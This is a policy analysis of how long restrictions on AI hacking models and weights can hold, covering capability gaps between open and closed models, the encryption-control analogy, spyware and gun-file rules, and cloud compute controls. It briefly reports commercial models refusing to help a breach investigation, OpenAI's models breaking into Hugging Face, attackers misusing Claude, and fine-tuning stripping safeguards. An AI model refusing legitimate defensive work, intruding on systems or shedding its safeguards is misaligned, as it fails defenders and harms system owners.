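Anthropic's September report describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic connects to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, attackers used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks, so their requests appeared to come from an innocent customer. The attackers used ordinary Claude models, and Anthropic found no hacking operations on Fable or Mythos.

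Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it cannot count the ones it missed. The cases show that safeguards sometimes fail against capable attackers, but not how often. Now that GLM-5.3 is available, some of the same groups may move to a private copy of an open model, where no host can close their accounts.

### Independent development

Another developer may reach the same ability with its own researchers and chips. Once it does, an order that restricts only the first company cannot contain that ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute had measured, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

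*SoK* (2026), a November review of AI systems that look for software flaws, tracks how long other systems take to match the first one to reach a given level. Publicly available systems caught up within seven to nine months, and open-weight models caught up within 10 to 14 months at finding and confirming flaws. The review treats these delays as upper limits. The dates cannot show whether a developer caught up through its own research, distillation, or both, as Z.ai probably did.

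### The earliest route

A rule protects a capability only until the first route opens. If T₁ to T₅ are the times at which the five routes open, the protection lasts for:

T = min(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄, T₅)

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses this formula in an economic model of decisions to release or withhold weights. It applies the formula to each group separately, because a state agency can use routes that a small company cannot.

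Suppose an American laboratory offers a hacking model only to vetted customers, and officials want to know how long the restriction will keep the capability from a foreign criminal group. The estimates below are invented for illustration.

| Route | Average wait | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign developer publishes comparable weights | 12 months | 1.0 |
| Someone sells access to a distilled copy | 24 months | 0.5 |
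| A rival sells the same ability with weak controls | 60 months | 0.2 |
| The group finds a lasting way past the safeguards | 60 months | 0.2 |
| The group obtains stolen weights | 120 months | 0.1 |

If each route opened exactly on its average date, the protection would last 12 months, until the foreign publication. Perfect security against theft would not change that, but preventing the publication would extend the protection to 24 months, when the distilled copy would arrive.

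The real dates are uncertain, which makes the expected protection shorter. Commey assumes that each route has a constant chance of opening at any moment and that the routes are independent, so their rates can be added:

1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.0 per year

average protection = 1 ÷ 2.0 = 0.5 years, or 6 months

That is half the average wait for the fastest route, because any of the five might open early. The chance that all five stay closed for a year is e⁻², or about 14 per cent. Eliminating theft would raise the average wait until the first route opens to only 6.3 months, while eliminating distillation would raise it to 8.

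In practice, the routes are not independent, because a company that distils a model may then publish the result. Stopping distillation might therefore also delay foreign publication and gain officials more than two months.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Measurements of the gap between open and closed models are the best available evidence on how long a rule can stay effective before a foreign developer publishes a comparable model. In July 2026 AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

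AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In one set of tests, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In the other set, the models attacked simulated computer networks. One of these attacks required 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, and each model tried it ten times. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did worse.

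These networks had no defenders or alarms, so the results do not show how well the models would attack a company that has them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The open models were nearly as capable as the closed ones, and a full run on a network cost less with them, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models.

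Other researchers have used different measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compared scores on prominent general tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and measures how long before each open model's release a closed model first matched its score. CAISI ran its own tests on GLM-5.2.

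| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February | General tests | Less than a year |
| Epoch AI, May | Its general index | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
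| *SoK*, November | Finding and confirming software flaws | At most 10 to 14 months |

All these figures measure the age of the closed models that open models have just matched. They do not predict when open models will match today's best closed model. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, equal to a closed model from 3.4 months before, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. On Epoch's index, the best model scored 159 in May, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. Open models had to gain 15 points in about six months to stay the same distance behind.

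The gap also depends on the ability. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models in software engineering, but a joint British and American test found it far behind them at hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to the news site The Decoder. The report mentions distillation as a possible explanation. That would fit Z.ai's experience, because a competitor can collect coding answers freely while the host's filters withhold hacking answers. If so, a restriction on hacking ability may last longer than one on general ability.

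### How much use goes to open models

A restriction on hosts of closed models affects only the people who use those models. Nobody has a complete count of open-model use, because the use of private copies isn't reported. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025, and Chinese models, many of them open, accounted for most of the usage among its top models in 2026.

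*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American host known mainly for open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That was twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. The comparison leaves out ChatGPT and five months of growth at OpenAI, so it cannot be used to calculate market share.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that open models' share rises and falls with their relative price and ability, so customers seem willing to switch in either direction. A government that made hosted models harder to use would probably push some customers to open ones, including some it did not want to restrict.

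### What a few months are worth

If open models catch up within months, a restriction may seem to impose a large burden for little benefit. Uren (2026) made this argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* in June, soon after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren argues that governments can no longer confine hacking ability to trustworthy users, so the effort should go into defence.

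But AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Members of Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models were widely available. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead of closed models at about six months. It argues that, if those models are aligned with human interests, they could use that time to warn people about the danger of AI systems acting against humans and to plan a response.

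Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered, using about $1,000 of computing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that defenders can use open models too, but that a hospital adapts more slowly than a criminal group.

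Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before the attackers get an equivalent model. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers get the ability at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts at most τ years, the chance is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In the earlier example, attackers needed six months on average (λ = 2). Defenders who need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) would finish before the attackers and within a one-year head start about 55 per cent of the time. Defenders who need two years (μ = 0.5) would do so about 18 per cent of the time, and doubling the attackers' average wait to a year would raise that only to about 26 per cent. Spending on faster repairs may therefore do more good than spending on a longer delay.

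Commey also warns that withholding a model can delay the wrong people, because a state agency may steal the weights or use a foreign substitute while a volunteer who maintains widely used software goes without. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing weights immediately with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders followed by release in 31 per cent, and permanent control in 18 per cent. These shares changed a great deal when Commey altered the range of assumptions, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is best. Permanent control did best where casual misuse was severe and determined attackers were slow to find substitutes.

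A few months help less against biological weapons, because defences against them take years. Astral Codex Ten still argues against banning open weights in advance. The author reasons that most past bioterrorists killed nobody and that AI would make attackers slightly better before it made them vastly better, so a small attack would probably come first and governments would then act. The author concedes that AI might improve too quickly for that warning to arrive. A ban imposed after an attack would also miss the copies people already had.

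## Does the encryption record predict the fate of weight controls?

Opponents of controls on model weights often cite the encryption controls of the 1990s as evidence that such rules cannot work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed the export control of cryptography as an example of poor regulation that AI policy should learn from. The comparison became common in the summer of 2026, after the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models.

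### The argument from analogy

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Model weights are information that anyone with a copy can copy again at almost no cost, like encryption code.
2. The American controls on encryption failed.
3. They failed because governments cannot contain information that is so easy to copy.
4. Controls on model weights will therefore fail too.

TechCrunch drew the parallel in a history of the encryption dispute in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, say that the encryption controls failed and that open-weight models raise the same problem in a new form. *The Open Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, concludes that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". Gomes wants governments to build their rules into AI chips instead, but accepts that access limits can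 sometimes reduce real risks.

*America Should Out-Open China*, by the American cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, argues that criminals and hostile states were never going to use the Clipper chip, which gave federal agencies a way to decrypt calls. On this view, a restriction not only fails but also leaves law-abiding people with weaker tools than their attackers.

The conclusion that weight controls will fail follows only if encryption controls failed in a sense that also matters for weights, and if easy copying caused that failure.

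### What a copy is worth

Weights are certainly easy to copy. *Classified Frontier* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, mentions that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, even printed the weights of GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, as a book. PGP's source code left the United States in printed form too, but nobody could export a modern model that way. If each byte of Kimi K3's weights took two printed characters, and a page held 3,000 characters, the file would fill:

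1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 2 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10⁹ pages

The billion pages are unnecessary because the same file fits on a portable hard drive. But someone who copied PGP in 1991 could run it on a home computer, whereas someone who copies K3 needs a server that few individuals own. A person who copies a very large model can therefore use it only with access to such hardware.

### Whether the encryption controls failed

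The encryption controls kept encryption weak or absent in most ordinary products until the late 1990s, but they never stopped major foreign powers or determined individuals from obtaining strong encryption. The National Research Council committee credited the controls with a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, call them "remarkably effective" at reducing its use, in the United States as well as abroad. Whether the controls failed therefore depends on whether the aim was to deny strong encryption to adversaries or to keep most of the world's messages readable.

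That partial success was valuable to an agency that intercepted communications in bulk. A similarly patchy control on weights would help against harms that grow with the number of people who have a model, such as fraud or routine hacking. It would help much less against a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, because one determined group with a copy could do enormous harm.

Different people might evade weight controls than evaded encryption controls. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* predicts that controls on open models will be porous, but notes that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may depend more on open ones. In the 1990s, a small group could get strong encryption from a free program. If nobody published frontier weights, small groups today would have no equivalent, so a control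 might hold them back better than the encryption rules did, though states would be about as hard to stop as before.

### Why the encryption controls ended

The encryption controls ended when online trade needed encryption, Congress threatened to change the law, and allied governments stopped cooperating. Easy copying cannot be the whole explanation, because the government kept the controls for almost nine years after PGP reached the internet. Netscape and Microsoft were still shipping weakened products to foreigners long after anyone could download strong encryption.

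In 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to lift controls on mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits, which implied that members would control anything stronger. Then evidence emerged about ECHELON, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic. According to Diffie and Landau, many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying for its companies, and European governments that had disagreed about encryption now agreed that they wanted more of it. The European Union lifted its internal controls in June 2000.

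The June 2026 order has had a similar but milder effect. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. An American control on weights would need allied help, since a model published in Paris is as easy to download as one published in San Francisco.

The government also found that it could manage without the controls. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new limits on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the proposal within weeks. Diffie and Landau explain that traffic analysis, the study of who contacts whom and when, seemed to help more against terrorists than reading their messages. If controls on a dangerous model failed, officials might have no substitute as good, which makes the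 controls more important but no more likely to work.

### Encryption and frontier weights compared

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to produce | One programmer could write a strong program | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Producers | Hundreds of companies and volunteers in many countries | A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese |
| Scarce chips | Not needed | Tens of thousands for training, and many to serve the public |
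| Knowledge of the method | Published from the 1970s | General method published, but much of the data and engineering secret |
| Foreign supply | Many separate security products, few mass-market programs | Free Chinese models, months behind the best |
| Who gains from wide use | Almost anyone with data to protect, including criminals | Businesses, researchers and defenders, and also attackers |

Most of these differences make weights easier to control before publication. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at three to five billion dollars and its power needs at 130 to 180 megawatts. They cite an index in which the top fifty models all come from the United States and China, and those two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. Officials today can list nearly everyone able to train a frontier model, whereas a regulator in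 the 1990s could not have listed everyone able to write a good encryption program.

The cost of matching a given model falls quickly, though. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. For a model whose training cost 50 million dollars in 2023, three years of such progress would mean:

36 months ÷ 8 months = 4.5 halvings

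$50 million ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ $2.2 million

Cheaper chips would reduce the figure further. The high cost of training therefore protects the newest models but gives almost no protection to those that are a few years old.

High cost also does not stop governments that badly want a substitute. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. Satellite navigation is closer to frontier AI than encryption is in cost, number of producers and the power to switch off a running service. Its history still suggests that a country that withholds a useful technology will eventually face competitors, even among its friends.

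Chinese companies may respond to controls in the same way. Truth on the Market describes a study of a 2007 American export rule aimed at China. The rule reduced imports of the controlled goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Clinton, lists encryption among the American technologies whose buyers turned to alternatives because export rules were too strict. He adds in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that leakage mattered little when the United States had no hostile near-competitor, but can matter a lot now.

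Weights look harder to control than encryption in one respect, the availability of foreign alternatives. Encryption controls worked best in the mass market, where American programs had few foreign rivals, but a foreign company that is denied an American model in 2026 can download a Chinese one the same day.

Wide use of AI models also has different effects from wide use of encryption. Encryption mainly protects its user, although it can hide a crime, while a model with hacking skills can protect its user or attack someone else. Coin Center recounts that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial frontier models, which refused to process the attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, so the investigation didn't send the stolen credentials outside the company. This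 is good evidence that defenders need models that will process dangerous material. They may not need models that anyone can download, though, since a host can also offer vetted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

### Controls on spyware

Governments have tried to control other kinds of software since 2000, and two of these attempts provide more recent evidence than the encryption record.

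After the 2011 Arab uprisings, campaigners revealed that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that used them against dissidents. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement expanded their list of controlled goods to include equipment for monitoring internet traffic and systems for producing, operating or delivering "intrusion software", which gets past a device's protections to take data or control it.

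*Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) describes how differently the members acted on that decision. The European Union adopted the change fairly quickly. In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2015, but security researchers and companies objected that it was far too broad. Companies that test a client's network use many of the same tools as spies, and researchers who find a flaw must be able to send the details to a software maker abroad. The department withdrew the proposal. American negotiators then obtained exemptions in 2016 and 2017 for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and the United States adopted the amended control in 2021.

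The control has had some effect on companies. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher with selling to Turkey without the required licence. But Wassenaar's 42 members do not include Israel, the home of NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware. A European Parliament inquiry found that several EU governments had used Pegasus in breach of EU law, which a limit on exports from Europe could not have prevented. Korzak also notes that companies can move their offices to a country with looser rules, and that governments do not collect licensing data in a form that would let anyone measure the overall effect.

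The episode is a poor guide to controls on published weights, because the Wassenaar lists exempt software in the public domain. It is more useful as an example of how hard such rules are to draft. Officials wanted to stop a few companies from selling to repressive governments, but their first American rule would have burdened thousands of people who protect networks. A licence requirement for models with hacking skills would face the same difficulty, because defenders want the same skills.

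### Files for printing guns

The control on gun files, unlike the one on spyware, covers published material. In 2018 the federal government settled Defense Distributed's lawsuit over the 2013 order to remove its files and agreed to let the company publish them, but several states sued to keep them offline. New regulations would then have freed all such files from control except those in machine code, according to *The History of Code is Free Speech* by hoffmang9, a campaigner for publication.

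The 2020 regulations moved most civilian guns from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. They also created Commerce's licence requirement for posting ready-to-use files for a gun's frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun itself. A court order kept the files under the State Department's rules until 2021. Drawings and other files that a machine cannot use directly may circulate without a licence, much as encryption code once could in print but not on disk.

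Defense Distributed reopened its website in 2020 as a paid service that checked its customers were in the United States. It was already too late to recall the files, because people had downloaded the company's first printable pistol about 100,000 times in the two days before the 2013 order, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites. New designs also came from abroad. In 2020 a German designer released the FGC-9, a gun that needs no regulated parts, and resistance fighters in Myanmar later built copies of it.

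The rule on gun files probably keeps some of them off American websites, where people could otherwise find them through a search engine. Nobody seems to have measured how many guns it has prevented. Like the encryption controls, it makes access harder for casual users but hardly slows determined ones. But a gun file is small and works with a hobbyist's printer, whereas a frontier model needs far more hardware.

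### What follows from the record

The history very strongly supports one claim, that nobody can recall a published file. PGP, the printable pistol and Meta's leaked LLaMA model all stayed available after someone with authority objected. The claim follows from how copying works, so it would be true even without these cases. A rule against publishing can still be useful because it can deter a company from releasing a file, but it needs to be in force before the release, since afterwards it can only be used to punish the publisher.

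The encryption record is much weaker evidence on whether a few firms can guard files they never publish. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security specialist Alec Muffett argues that they cannot, citing failed attempts to protect Unix source code, cryptography and copyrighted music. But AT&T licensed the Unix code to many universities, and record companies sold music to millions of people. A closed model's weights stay with its developer and perhaps a few cloud companies.

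Encryption offers two closer cases with opposite outcomes. RSA Data Security kept its RC2 and RC4 methods secret, but the National Research Council recorded that both had appeared on the internet by 1996. RSA's customers had shipped them inside products that a skilled engineer could take apart. The NSA put its own secret method, Skipjack, in the Clipper chip, which it designed to resist tampering. Skipjack stayed secret until the agency itself published it in 1998. However, few people wanted Skipjack, while several governments probably want frontier weights. The two cases suggest that a secret lasts longer when its owner does not give copies to customers, which favours hosted models, but they do not show how long a laboratory could protect its weights from an intelligence service.

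There is strong evidence that commercial services obey controls. American software companies weakened their products for years, Defense Distributed screened its customers, and Anthropic shut off two models within hours. Some companies went further than the law required. Kerberos, a system for checking users' identities, contained a little code that could also keep messages secret. The rules exempted products that only checked identity, but most websites offering Kerberos removed all of its encryption code, including the part that checked identities, for fear of breaking the rules. One company told the National Research Council committee that it had removed every encryption feature from a product for similar reasons.

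Corgea, a security software company that sympathises with the analogy, concedes this difference in *The Crypto Wars Are Back*. It says a model "isn't public math" but a product that a company serves to customers through "a real chokepoint". Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, similarly distinguishes a continuously running service from the file transfers that export law was designed for. Governments had no such service to switch off when they controlled encryption, because each customer received the program. A government therefore has more power over hosted models than it had over encryption, but only over hosts within its reach and only while their customers lack a good alternative.

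### Whether Chinese open models have removed the difference

A supporter of the analogy can accept all this and still argue that it no longer matters, because guarding closed weights protects very little if Chinese companies publish models that are nearly as good. In that case, the argument about published files would be enough to decide the question.

The reply is strongest for general ability and ordinary software work, where Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models at its release. K3 was further behind in hacking. The British and American testing bodies jointly tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 for the best earlier open-weight model. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading closed models did so on about 20 of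 the 41 flaws. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

Woodward and Rogoyski, who report these figures, add that the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models. The comparison measures how much more a thief would gain by stealing the closed models' weights than by downloading K3. It understates how useful K3 is to an attacker choosing between it and a guarded service. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 narrowed the difference further in August.

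Guarding closed weights thus still protects the abilities that the newest closed models have and no published model does. Those abilities change every few months. The reply also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models, which the Chinese government's draft export rules of October put in doubt. The analogy's supporters are therefore right so far only about abilities that an open model has already matched.

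Hoefer describes two tests that officials could use to decide what to control. Under an incremental-risk test, they would restrict a model only if it gave an adversary something new, while under a capability-based test they would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else was available. The State Department took the capability-based approach to encryption, since it could ignore foreign products, and it kept restricting American companies after their customers had other sources. The Diffusion Rule came closer to the incremental-risk test, because its threshold would have risen with the best published model.

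The incremental test fits the evidence on leakage better, but Hoefer warns that it is hard to apply. Officials would need to know what every model in the world can currently do. CAISI already tests American models with their safeguards removed, but the government has published no standard linking its findings to restrictions. A capability-based test is easier to run, so officials may come to rely on it. Its defenders can also fairly argue that nobody can take back an ability once it has been exported, and that waiting for proof that a model's abilities are new may mean acting too late.

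Governments without frontier developers have a reason to collect weights before anyone restricts them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to assume that a foreign government could change the availability of any open model, and to keep lawful copies and the machines to run them. A later American or Chinese rule could stop those countries from getting newer models, but could not take away the copies they had stored.

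## Cloud hosts and computing power as a point of control for open models

The largest open models need so much hardware that most people can use them only on somebody else's computers, whose owners can turn customers away or record what they do. A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, but a government can still regulate the companies that run open models and the companies that rent out chips. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has used its export rules on chips to limit how much computing power foreign data centres supply to Chinese companies.

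### What it takes to run an open model

The memory a model needs depends on how many weights it has and how many bits, or binary digits, store each one:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers have usually published weights at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits cuts the memory to a quarter, often with only a small loss of quality. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so at 4 bits it needs:

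2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The published file takes up 1.56 terabytes, about 4.5 bits per weight, so Moonshot must have rounded most of the weights already.

| Model size | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | A machine that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A good laptop, or a desktop with one gaming card |
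| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | A top-end laptop, or one data-centre chip |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.3 TB | 336 GB | One server with eight Nvidia H100 chips |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | One server with eight newer B300 chips, or a cluster of three H100 servers |

Running K3 takes more memory than the weights alone occupy, because each conversation also uses memory while the model works on it, and K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI calculation. Sixty-four B300s would have about 18 terabytes of memory in total, nearly 12 times the size of the weights file. A commercial service needs the extra capacity to answer many people quickly.

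Someone willing to wait needs much less. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, published a parts list for a $6,000 computer that ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model without accelerators, at six to eight tokens a second. K3 would need about twice as much memory. Six tokens a second is roughly half a million a day, which is plenty for one person with a dangerous question but far too slow for a criminal group that wants hundreds of AI agents attacking companies at once.

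### What hosts and compute providers can see

Unlike a host, a compute provider only rents out machines, and the customer loads whatever model it likes. The big cloud companies do both, but they can see much less of what a customer does on a rented machine than on a hosted model.

| Possible duty | Host | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Verify customers | Can check identity and payment | Can check identity and payment |
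| Keep logs | Requests and answers | Chips rented, hours, network traffic |
| Limit use | Tokens per account | Chips per customer |
| Run filters | On requests and answers | Not without looking inside the customer's machine |
| Refuse some models | By leaving them out of its catalogue | Only if it inspects the customer's files |

Filters matter most for open models, because anyone can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that fine-tuning removes these safeguards but that controls on the platform around the model can survive. A host could put classifiers around K3, much as Anthropic did around Fable 5, and customers could not switch them off.

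A host can easily refuse a model if it offers only a short list of its own choosing, but this is harder if customers can upload their own versions. The host could compare each file's fingerprint with a list of banned ones. However, changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the host would also have to test how the model behaves.

Hosts have little reason to adopt safeguards such as identity checks on their own, since a customer who dislikes them can move to another host of the same model in minutes. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage among the hosts it covers. Truth on the Market argues that access providers can prevent misuse most cheaply. This argument is weaker for hosts of open models, because a host may know little about the dangerous abilities of a model it did not train and would need test results from the developer or a government body.

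### Proposals for customer checks

Khawam thinks export controls need chokepoints, and computing power is an obvious candidate. Researchers proposed using it this way years before the dispute over Kimi K3. In 2023, the AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the US government should require compute providers to check the customers who develop advanced AI, as banks check theirs to prevent money laundering. Heim and other researchers later described how compute providers could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules.

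In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report the ones training large models. It had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

The department has since imposed a narrower duty through chip licences. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to send Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. In return, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains, the Chinese buyer must vet its own customers, including those who only rent the chips remotely. American officials can impose this duty on a Chinese company because it wants the chips, but they will find it hard to check what happens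 inside a Chinese data centre.

Duties on hosts would leave people free to publish and download weights, a freedom the companies behind the July 2026 industry letter wanted to protect. Some of those companies are hosts themselves and would bear the cost of complying.

Ansari's study is the most systematic look at which checks would work while a model is running. It covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying what a provider is doing, and enforcing limits. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using evidence from four vendors. For 15 of the 20, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.

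That rating covers only whether the technology exists, not whether it would satisfy a regulator or withstand an attack. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one step less favourably. The favourable ratings also assume an honest host and a user of low or medium skill. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

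Cloud providers can check customers more easily when they rent chips for training than when they use a hosted model. Someone who wants thousands of chips for three months is a large, identifiable customer, and the provider has time to ask questions. A model host has far more customers, and software generates many of their requests. A user can also spread requests across many accounts, as Anthropic says the companies distilling Claude did.

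### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to BIS's 2009 opinion on remote use, which put cloud computing capacity outside the export rules. In July, the White House also accused Moonshot of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand.

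The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the chips instead of redefining rental as an export. A company needs a licence to send or transfer advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargo list covers more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

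The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is strongest against operators that expect to buy more American chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit calculations, the sum is:

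990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which most American laws on frontier models begin to apply. But they could do the 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimated for DeepSeek-V3 in about 129 days, or run about eleven copies of K3 on 64 chips each. The threshold would therefore prevent very large training runs, but not modest ones or a fair-sized hosting business.

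BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of several unlinked data centres. That would be enough to serve customers or run separate experiments, but it would be difficult to train one large model that way.

Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers and those customers' owners, including indirect ones. Export law treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. If a Chinese company rented computing power through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, the data centre would have to trace the subsidiary's parent.

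The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it treats as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The rule leaves out many uses of computing power. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, and does not cover data centres that use only Chinese-designed and Chinese-made chips. A sale of chips within the United States is not an export, so the rule also appears not to cover a Chinese company renting machines in Virginia. The nationality test applies to the company, so the rule does not affect a European criminal who rents a server to run GLM-5.3.

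The rule also does not control what leaves the data centre. In the same document, BIS formally deleted the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented American chips, under a licence or below the threshold, can transfer the weights to China and publish them. The rule may slow the release of new Chinese open models by making training harder, but it does not affect models that people have already downloaded.

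BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments and will accept them until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked data centres to be main points of dispute.

### Small models, foreign hosts and private machines

Controls on hosts are weakest for models that fit on a home computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. If that gap still holds, and open models of any size still trail the best models by three months, duties on hosts would delay private use of a new ability by three to nine months after the first large open model had it.

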